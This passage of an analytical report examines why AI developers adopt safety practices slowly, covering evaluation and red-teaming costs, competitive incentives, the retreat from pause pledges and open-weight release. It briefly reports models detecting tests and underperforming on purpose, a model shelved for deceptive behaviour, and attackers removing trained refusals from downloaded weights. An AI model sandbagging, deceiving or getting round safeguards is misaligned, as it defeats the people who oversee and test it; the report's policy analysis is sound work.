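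Cyber results also need interpretation, because scores alone can mislead. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, covers three sets of tests. GLM-5.2 solved nothing in two of them, one requiring long attacks with many dependent stages and the other open-ended research on real targets. But the model often got through the early stages, and Irregular judged its overall cyber ability to be in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though less reliable.

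Models can also often detect when they are being tested. METR warns that they may then behave better, or deliberately do worse on tests of ability, so it has built automated monitors to catch cheating and underperformance. Such monitoring adds to the engineering now needed before anyone should rely on a low score.

Deciding whether to release a model takes few people and no computing power, but those people need the authority to delay a release and a rule they agreed on beforehand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a common rule, in which the developer sets a threshold some distance below the dangerous level of ability. This leaves time to prepare safeguards before a later model reaches that level.

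A developer also needs a way to respond to a bad result. Righetti thinks that recent classifiers against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of software engineers months to build, and he advises companies to start building them before a trial shows that they need them. A developer without such a team would have to choose between withholding its model and releasing it unprotected. Testing is less useful to a company in that position, so the cost of testing is only part of the case for the capacity view.

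### What the people cost

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimated the staff needed for an outside audit of one model. The table shows their figures for a strict regime that treats advanced AI as high-risk. They placed this regime one to three years in the future. Black-box access means testers can only send requests and read the answers, white-box access includes the weights, and grey-box access lies between the two.

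| Work | Staff | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting risks, safeguards and emergency procedures | 1–2 people for 1–4 weeks | None |
| Benchmarks that testers run by hand | 2–5 people for 1 week | Black-box |
| Expert red-teaming | 10–100 people for 1 month | Black-box or grey-box |
| Tests of autonomy, deception and weapons-related ability, with added tools | 10–100 people for 1 month | White-box |
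| Judging the evidence | 3–20 people for 1 month | None |

Stein and colleagues call their estimates rough, and their range of 10 to 100 people is wide. They also cite average salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for an engineer who works on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. At those salaries, a month of expert red-teaming would cost between $125,000 and $1.5 million in pay. The high end is close to the cost of the biology trial, and even the low end is far above the cost of running AISI's tests.

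Evaluators' budgets follow the same pattern. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile by a company that tracks nonprofits, puts METR's 2025 expenses at $8.2 million, slightly more than the $8 million training run mentioned earlier. Computing is a smaller share of this than one might expect, because METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, though it refuses payment from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support that October, although Epoch does much besides testing models. AISI has a government budget but still buys outside help. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a procurement listing, values one such contract at £5 million.

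Money doesn't quickly produce more specialists. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explains that METR has to judge increasingly complex safety arguments from the frontier labs, so it competes with those labs for staff who might otherwise work there. A smaller developer would need the same few people and would probably have less interesting models to offer them. This is the best evidence for Righetti's version of the capacity view, because an organisation could afford the tokens for AISI's tests many times over and still have nobody able to interpret the results.

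### Red-teaming from scope to retest

Red-teaming is similarly split between cheap and expensive work. It involves deciding what to attack, finding suitable testers, carrying out the attacks, sorting the results, fixing the faults and testing again. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of hostile prompts, and found that human judgement shaped the work throughout.

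The scope of red-teaming depended partly on practitioners' professional backgrounds, which affected whether they saw it as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Some wanted to study the ways around safeguards that users were already sharing, while others wanted to fill a technical or regulatory gap. A company with only one kind of specialist may therefore overlook whole classes of harm. Microsoft's red team tries to avoid this by working from a shared scheme of threats, described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The paper also stresses attacks on the whole product, including the software around the model, an approach that would suit a deployer.

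The scope of testing determines which testers a company needs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about whether a system could help someone make weapons. A product for several countries also needs testers who know those countries' languages and cultures, since most public collections of hostile prompts are in English.

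The attacks can be very cheap if testers rely on those collections. AdvBench contains 500 items, HarmBench about 2,400 and BeaverTails about 30,000. At a generous 10,000 tokens per item, HarmBench would use 24 million tokens, which would cost about $20 at the token price of a Claude Opus range run. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that risks also arise over the course of a conversation and in exchanges across languages and cultures, which a list of single prompts is likely to miss. Skilled people have to hold those conversations. Some of the material is distressing, so Sinha and colleagues advise limiting testers' exposure and offering them support afterwards.

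Sorting the results takes longer than counting refusals. The practitioners had trouble with choosing measures, the diversity of the test material and the context of each answer. For example, the same medical advice could be harmless to a nurse and dangerous to a frightened teenager. A classifier can sort the results first, but someone still has to check for its mistakes and decide which faults deserve attention.

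A small change to the code often removes a fault in ordinary software, but a fault in an AI system may not be fixable this way. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, so teams have to surround the model with other protections. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes the usual remedy for a harmful answer as training the model further on the prompts that caused it and then attacking the model again. Developers may repeat this cycle several times before and after release. A deployer without the model's weights can carry out the attacks but has to ask its supplier for the retraining.

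### The charge of security theatre

Critics doubt that red-teaming, as companies practise it, does what the companies claim. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent AI industry cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found that basic questions remained open, including what the term covers and what role red-teaming could play in regulation. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to protect anyone.

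Spelda and Stritecky object more generally that testers can try only a tiny sample of the inputs a model might receive, so a clean result can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. They conclude that red-teaming helps companies make their safety claims acceptable but doesn't make those claims dependable. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts also focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, although red-teaming began as a way to question an entire plan.

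*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which Sinha and Feffer helped to write, proposes to remedy the lack of standards by treating AI red-teaming as a branch of the older practice in computer security, which already has written rules of engagement, structured threat models and agreed procedures for disclosing faults. The paper draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security. It found no AI papers that reported the planning stage before an engagement, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. The review covers published research, so company teams may plan more carefully than it suggests. Some specialists object that AI systems differ too much from ordinary software to fit the same rules. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers look for the weakest point in a system, whether it is in the model or in the code around it.

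Better procedures wouldn't overcome the sampling problem, but ordinary software testing has the same problem, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop testing software. Red-teaming is useful for finding faults. It becomes theatre when a company cites it as proof that no faults remain, or when the findings could never have changed the release.

The reply only partly supports the capacity view. Credible red-teaming costs more than the loose kind because written rules, suitable experts and a disclosure process all take staff. But a bank or software firm that already employs a security red team could train it to test AI, which Sinha and colleagues expect to be easier and cheaper than building separate institutions. Organisations with no such team are the most tempted to run a public set of prompts and publish the pass rate, since this costs very little and can look much like credible red-teaming.

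### What the costs leave unexplained

A lack of people and money explains well why smaller organisations don't adopt the most demanding safety practices. Few organisations could staff a biology trial or a month of expert red-teaming, and a two-person team of fine-tuners could do neither. It explains less well why they don't adopt cheaper practices, especially if they already train large models. Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters. A company that can build such a model has engineers who could run an existing set of cyber tests on it for a few thousand dollars, even if they needed outside help to interpret the results. Staged release also doesn't require a laboratory or a panel of experts, and Z.ai followed Anthropic's example on cyber-capable models within about four months.

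The view explains delays in written policies least well. Stein and colleagues estimate that one or two people could document a model's risks, safeguards and emergency procedures in one to four weeks. DeepSeek published its safety policy about two years after it had clearly matched the original GPT-4, a delay that a shortage of writers can't explain. A defender of the view could answer that a serious policy commits a company to the expensive tests it describes, so a company without the staff to run them may sensibly wait to publish. That would be a fair excuse for a start-up with twenty employees, but it is much less convincing for DeepSeek, which had the people and money to train a series of models close to the frontier.

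## The view that prevention pays late and competition pays now

DeepSeek had the money for a safety policy about two years before it published one. On the incentive view, companies delay like this because they gain little from acting early. Supporters can draw on decades of research into how new practices spread and a simpler argument about what happens when one competitor slows down and another doesn't.

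Much of the research goes back to Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who studied how farmers and villagers take up new ideas. He used the term *preventive innovation* for an idea that people adopt now to lower the chance of something unwanted later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributed the slow spread of such ideas partly to delayed rewards. The reward may also never arrive, as *Healthy Food as a New Technology* points out about eating well. Even when prevention works, the adopter sees nothing happen, which Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, call a non-event. A lab that delays a model for two months of extra tests, and then has no disaster, can't tell whether the delay prevented one.

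Rogers (2003) gives the example of scurvy in *Diffusion of Innovations*. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave three teaspoons of lemon juice a day to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, but by the middle of the voyage scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships. James Lind, a navy physician, confirmed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured the disease. Although the British navy readily accepted new ships and guns, it did not adopt citrus fruit until 1795, and merchant ships did not until 1865.

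Lind's scurvy patients recovered within days and the navy was losing its own crews, so the slow adoption of his remedy is not clearly a case of delayed reward. Rogers points to competing remedies and Lind's low standing in naval medicine. Prevention can therefore spread slowly even when the adopter would benefit soon, so better incentives may not be enough to speed it up.

### A safety policy compared with a more capable model

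Rogers explains how quickly an innovation is adopted by how potential adopters perceive five of its attributes. *Relative advantage* is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. *Compatibility* is how well it fits people's values, experience and needs, and *complexity* is how hard it is to understand and use. *Trialability* is how easily people can test it on a small scale, and *observability* is how easily others can see its results. According to *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, these attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates. The table applies them to a developer deciding where to put its effort.

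| Attribute | Safety policy | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Lowers the chance of a rare harm that would fall mostly on others | Can attract customers and investors within weeks |
| Compatibility | Gives someone the power to upset a launch plan | Fits what the company already does and sells |
| Complexity | Short to write, but requires hard judgements about risk | Very hard to build, but engineers know how to measure success |
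| Trialability | Can start with one model and one risk, though a promise to stop gets no real test until a crisis | Can start with small training runs |
| Observability | Outsiders can see the document but not the accidents it prevents | Benchmarks show the improvement at once |

These entries are judgements, since companies rarely publish how they weigh such choices. The more capable model rates higher than the policy on relative advantage and compatibility, which Rogers considers particularly important, and on observability. The policy arguably rates better on complexity, because writing a policy takes far less work than training a better model.

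Rogers also notes that innovations that are only ideas spread more slowly than physical products because they are harder to observe. A safety policy is almost entirely an idea, but publishing it makes part of it visible. That may be why companies adopt the document more readily than the tests and powers behind it.

In a survey by Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, the preventive quality of solar power, its role in limiting climate change, raised people's intention to adopt it more than any other factor did. They had expected it to make people less willing, as the theory predicts. The 284 people who completed the survey were visitors to a Finnish electricity company's website, and they answered questions about renting a panel in a solar park or switching to a solar electricity contract. But these people chose to take part, and they stated intentions rather than spending money. The schemes were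 also cheap, with a basic fee of about €4 a month for the contract. People may value prevention when it costs little, but an AI company also has to think about its competitors.

### Two developers and a delay

A household that boils its drinking water, another of Rogers's examples, doesn't lose customers to a neighbour who doesn't bother. A developer that delays a model might. Suppose that developers A and B have similar models ready, and each can release now or delay for three months of fuller testing. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars:

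- A delay costs the developer 10 in testing and late sales.
- If only one developer delays, customers worth 30 move to the other.
- Each untested release causes expected harm of 100. Outsiders bear 84 of this and each developer bears 8, because an accident damages trust in both.

| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A −10, B −10, outsiders 0 | A −48, B +22, outsiders −84 |
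| **A releases now** | A +22, B −48, outsiders −84 | A −16, B −16, outsiders −168 |

Both developers would rather delay together (−10 each) than release together (−16 each). But A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B delays, A gets 22 instead of −10. If B releases, A gets −16 instead of −48. The advantage is the same in both cases:

*cost of delay + customers at stake − own share of the harm = 10 + 30 − 8 = 32*

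B faces the same choice, so both release and outsiders lose 168.

Even without the 30 in customers, a developer would do better by 2 to release the model untested, because a delay costs it 10 and spares it only 8 of the harm. Competition raises that advantage to 32. Both developers would therefore choose to delay if whoever released an untested model had to pay more than 32 of the 84 that outsiders lose.

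Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so they can make promises that depend on what others do. Anthropic makes such promises in its current policy for models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own models until it can. It will also delay while it has a clear lead. Promises like these could get A and B to delay together, but only if each knows what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

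Broader offers to slow down also depend on competitors doing the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But they all wanted several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none offered to stop first.

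### What a working policy requires

The argument about cost also applies to safety policies. One or two people could write a policy in a few weeks, but the parts that let it change a decision are expensive: usable thresholds, someone with the authority to stop a release, security for the model and independent review.

Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the question. Anthropic also had to revise its threshold for AI that automates AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell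 when a model has crossed a threshold.

Someone must then be able to act on the result. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and release and checks that safety work has enough resources. Staff can report breaches anonymously and can go to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had doubts about this kind of authority at other companies. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, Meta's policy gives its board no power over deployment, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. When a safety officer blocks a release, the company loses far more in sales than it pays the officer.

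Security matters because a thief who copies the weights can ignore every other rule in the policy. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but it doesn't commit to reaching that level alone. Williams and Freund explain that this level would protect a model against theft by hostile states. RAND considers the next level impossible at present and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says the less demanding level 3 protections it introduced in May 2025 proved affordable.

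Independent review requires qualified outsiders and a company willing to let them criticise it in public. Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers see its risk reports with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims. Another outside party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic considers wider review impractical for now because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that the company could help create some by committing to work with them.

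Safety practices burden a company most when it finds a danger. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund point out that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A policy with vague thresholds and no power to stop a release avoids this problem, so it is also the least burdensome kind to copy.

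### The retreat from pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic has explained its decision in the most detail. When it dropped its pledge in February, it described a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

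An Anthropic executive put this more bluntly to TIME, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, the company added that its ambiguous thresholds made a weak public case for joint action and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

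The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's revised policy lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and that Meta had retreated as well. Google DeepMind's chief executive has given a reason similar to Anthropic's. Semafor reports that the heads of both companies suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' involvement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat their harsher judgements with care, but Anthropic's own documents confirm what it gave up.

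Competition is also a convenient excuse, because every company can point to the others. Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change, argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever its leaders disagree with the result. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that there had been less political will for this than he had hoped. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. They prefer an honest change to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, but they argue that by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

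Rogers found that most people judge a new idea more by what others tell them about it than by scientific studies. Anthropic's first policy had this kind of influence. By the company's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. A company now considering a pause pledge can see that the first company to make one has given it up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding the risk reports and published safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

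The retreat may affect what followers' policies contain more than whether they publish them, since DeepSeek still published a policy more than nine months later. Rogers uses *re-invention* to mean the changes people make to an innovation as they adopt it. He found that innovations spread faster and last longer when people can adapt them. A safety policy is very easy to adapt, because a company can keep the headings and leave out the power to stop a release. This flexibility helps policies spread, but it also helps explain why they become weaker as they do.

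### Two delays in late 2026

Two AI companies shelved or delayed models in late 2026 despite competition. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it behaved deceptively. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay.

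OpenAI's decision to delay fits the payoff example if the developer's own share of the expected harm rises from 8 to more than 40, because delaying is then the better choice even when a competitor releases. OpenAI would have borne much of the harm itself, since a model that deceives its users is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The delay was also short. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

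Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. Nine months earlier, the company had given up its pledge to pause, and outsiders would receive much of the delay's benefit. But its smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Competition evidently allows delays of weeks, at least at frontier labs. Neither case shows that a company would accept a long or open-ended pause while others caught up. A developer that is already behind also has no lead to absorb a delay.

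### Reasons to adopt early

A company may benefit from adopting safety practices before anyone else does. For example, a safety policy can make its staff work faster on safeguards. Karnofsky says this was an original goal of such policies, and Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for blocking help with biological and chemical weapons. This benefit comes early and doesn't depend on what competitors do, but it matters little to a company that doesn't want the safeguards.

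Customer demand is a less certain reason. Galasso, in *The rise of risk-mitigating technologies*, argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had made people care much more about safety, and that companies should develop products to match. If AI customers behave the same way, demand for safety will rise after a major accident, and companies that already have good practices will benefit most. Before an accident, some customers may prefer a supplier that leaves safety decisions to them. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, objected to its poor grade in the institute's index, telling Axios that businesses using its models could build in the safety controls their circumstances required.

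A strong safety policy might also help a company recruit, which matters if specialists are as scarce as the capacity view suggests. One critic of Anthropic's change wrote under Karnofsky's post that people had made career decisions because of the pledge to pause. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. The exchange is weak evidence that safety policies attract staff, and it suggests that a company may lose some of their goodwill if it retreats from one.

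Reputation clearly matters to the larger companies, though it is unclear how much they will pay for it. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index completed its latest survey, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first. Answering a survey costs little, but Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This shows that a company will sometimes give up revenue to maintain a public position, but the dispute was about how a customer would use the model, not about testing it before release.

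Liability affects the payoffs most directly because it makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. The institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims over chatbots, including suits against OpenAI and Google, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. These cases involve identifiable victims and products. A biological attack planned with several AI models might be much harder to trace to one developer, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay. Liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to test how a chatbot treats vulnerable users than to set a threshold for biological weapons.

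### How to speed adoption

Rogers's research suggests several ways to help preventive practices spread. One is to offer related innovations as a package. During the Green Revolution, farmers received new rice and wheat varieties along with fertiliser, pesticides and planting advice, and those who adopted the whole package roughly tripled their yields. Another is to let people start small. In an Iowa study, every farmer tried hybrid seed corn on part of their land before switching completely. A smaller developer could likewise set one threshold for one risk on its next model, then expand the policy once the first test worked.

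Adoption also depends on who recommends the practice. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, a health worker spent two years urging 200 families to boil their water and persuaded only 11. She explained germs to people who saw no reason to believe in them, and she concentrated on women the other villagers didn't look to as models, including an outsider and one known for being ill. Rogers thought she should have worked through the village's opinion leaders. By the same reasoning, a small Chinese developer might learn more readily from Z.ai or DeepSeek than from an American lab with a much larger budget.

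Prevention campaigns based on diffusion theory have a mixed record. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) counts burglar alarms and flood insurance among the precautions that are hard to promote, and concludes that these campaigns have tended to work better than others. But *Social Networks Play a Complex Role in HIV Prevention Knowledge, Attitudes, Practices* describes a ten-year trial in several countries in which popular local people promoted HIV prevention. The trial found no difference in sexual risk practices or infection rates between their communities and a comparison group that received AIDS education.

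Persuasion is also limited when adopters compete. Developer A in the payoff example would still do better by releasing even if it understood the risk perfectly. Murcott's lecture notes, *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, list another influence on adoption from Rogers's work: whether adopters decide individually, decide together or follow an authority. A and B would both gain from deciding together if each could check that the other had kept its word.

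## The view that the practices depend on keeping control of the model

Even if developers A and B agreed to delay and could each check that the other had done so, some of their safeguards would stop working once either published its weights. On the control view, adoption looks slow partly because frontier labs designed the practices mainly for models on their own servers, so the practices fit poorly at companies that give their models away.

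### Safeguards on the server and in the weights

Filters, monitoring, account bans and the ability to withdraw a model all depend on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets none of them.

Two other safeguards are part of the model. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards are copied along with the weights, but anyone with a copy can alter it without the developer seeing. An attacker who probes a lab's filters leaves evidence and may lose the account, whereas one with a downloaded copy can try to undo the safeguards as often as they like. If they succeed, they can share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to make one.

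Trained refusals are easier to undo than data filtering, because they mostly change what a model will do and leave its knowledge in place. Filtering should hold up better in principle, since someone would need to have the missing knowledge in order to supply it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models, calls how well filtering works an active research question in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), and is hopeful mainly about dangers that depend on specialised knowledge.

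That qualification matters for cyberattacks, which draw on general programming skill. The extra training that produced GLM-5.3 was largely in coding and in finding security flaws. According to Z.ai's model card, the model's cyber ability grew "faster than we expected", with the largest gains in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. A developer can leave papers on a pathogen out of the training data, but it would struggle to leave out the programming material that also makes a model better at hacking. Alibaba and Tencent have nonetheless announced measures to reduce the attack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha.

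| Safeguard | What it depends on | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | The developer's accounts | Anyone can download a copy |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer's servers | Absent, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's servers | The developer can't see or stop use of a copy |
| Withdrawal | The developer's servers | Impossible for existing copies |
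| Trained refusals | The weights | Present at first, but users can undo them |
| Filtered training data | The weights | Probably harder to undo, though nobody knows by how much |
| Licence terms | The law | Restrain users who fear a lawsuit |

### Staged release of a hosted model

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can widen access in small steps. At first only its staff use the model, while they evaluate and red-team it. Then a few outside partners get access under contract. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

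If the partners' experience is reassuring, the developer can open the model to paying customers, with limits on volume and filters on the riskiest subjects. It may also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, where it can inspect their data. General release comes last, and even then the developer can reserve some abilities for certain users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

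After each step, the developer can widen access, hold it steady or narrow it again. The procedure is reasonable because the developer can act on incomplete evidence and then narrow access if that proves to be a mistake.

Exercising each of these powers requires staff. Someone has to check that an applicant who claims to defend a hospital network really does, and turn some applicants away. Filters produce false alarms, so the developer needs reviewers who can tell a student's security exercise from preparation for a real break-in. It also needs engineers on call to close an account or disable a feature, and a manager with the authority to order this even when the customer is large. Unlike an evaluation, this work continues for as long as the model is on sale.

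The developer also has to run the model. Uncompressed, GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes, according to figures collected by the German technology site KIberblick. Just holding one copy in memory would take 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Z.ai already sells access to its models, so it has such machines and a list of customers. A university group or a two-person team that publishes fine-tuned models on Hugging Face may have neither. Such a team could send the weights to a few trusted partners first, but a single leak would make them available to anyone.

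### When the last step can't be reversed

A developer's mistake can cost more when the model's weights are public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer misses a dangerous ability in its model, and criminals use it to do $1 million of damage a month. If the model is hosted and the developer notices and stops the misuse after two months, the total is $2 million. If the weights are public, the damage continues until defenders close the holes that the model exploits. If that takes 20 months, the total is $20 million. A test result that is good enough for a hosted release may therefore not be good enough for publishing the weights.

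Staged release still has some value for a developer that intends to publish. During the hosted stages, the developer can see how people use the model, fix faults and give defenders time to find and patch vulnerabilities. It can also decide not to publish. Alternatively, it can publish a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, although each smaller release was also irreversible.

A developer can do little about a model after publishing it. According to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's policy is to monitor public reports and research about its published models and take complaints through a contact address. That might help DeepSeek warn people or make its next model safer, but it won't change the copies already on other people's machines.

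Companies that host open-weight models can restore some control. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, so many will rent access from a host that could filter and monitor use as a frontier lab does. Z.ai makes limited use of this option in its licence for GLM-5.3. A company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The clause covers the largest cloud companies but exempts smaller hosts, which may have fewer staff to watch for misuse.

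Open-weight developers therefore need to do more of their safety work before release. Their evaluations have to cover both the model they trained and the models other people could make from it.

### Testing the misused version first

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined attacker might achieve with it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes this "malicious fine-tuning", in which the researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They gave the biology copy tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, and they trained the cybersecurity copy on hacking challenges. The researchers had more skill and computing power than most attackers have.

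The misused copies did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the high-risk level in the company's safety policy in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might raise biological capability slightly but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The first comparison uses a fixed standard, since a copy that had scored above the high-risk level would have been a problem whatever other companies had released. The second measures how much gpt-oss adds to what people can already download. That is a sensible way to judge any single release, but small additions accumulate. Ten successive releases that each raised capability by 3% would raise it by about a third in total.

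Thinking Machines relied mainly on the second comparison for Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it discussed in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own evaluations on weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks and general misuse, including harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to study the worst they could do.

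Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It also accepted that a model can make harm easier without being more capable than its competitors, for example because it handles images or is cheaper to customise. A developer that compared only benchmark scores would miss this risk.

For more capable models, Thinking Machines argues for *staged openness*. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, such as monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. A model too risky to publish now may become safe to publish later, once defenders have used it to repair their systems. The company adds that developers have to move through the stages quickly, because lessons from a year-old model may no longer be relevant.

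The argument is attractive, but it depends on a developer being willing to stop at a middle stage for as long as necessary. The Inkling case didn't test that willingness, because the evidence favoured release. Both cases show that losing control of a model later is no reason to skip evaluating it beforehand, since OpenAI and Thinking Machines had full control of their models during testing.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

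Z.ai provides a harder case, because it thought its model might be dangerous. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could meanwhile use the model in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that ordinary customers could buy access through Z.ai's coding subscriptions and API, but only vetted partners could use the most sensitive features for exploiting flaws. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing open weights.

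Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. It said it had used the delay to complete two more weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The model card gives capability scores but no results from that evaluation. KIberblick concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

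Z.ai clearly carried out a form of staged release, but it is much less clear that the evaluation could have changed the company's release plans. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had the results, and it published on time. A developer that is really waiting for evidence can set a target date, but it may miss that date because it can't know in advance when the evidence will satisfy it. Fasano and colleagues, who work for the competing developer Anthropic, judge that GLM-5.3 came out without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

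Two weeks is also short compared with the time defenders already had. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview four to five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so Z.ai's delay lengthened their head start by about a tenth. Z.ai's partners could still make good use of the two weeks. Z.ai says that its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write the fix and users have to install it.

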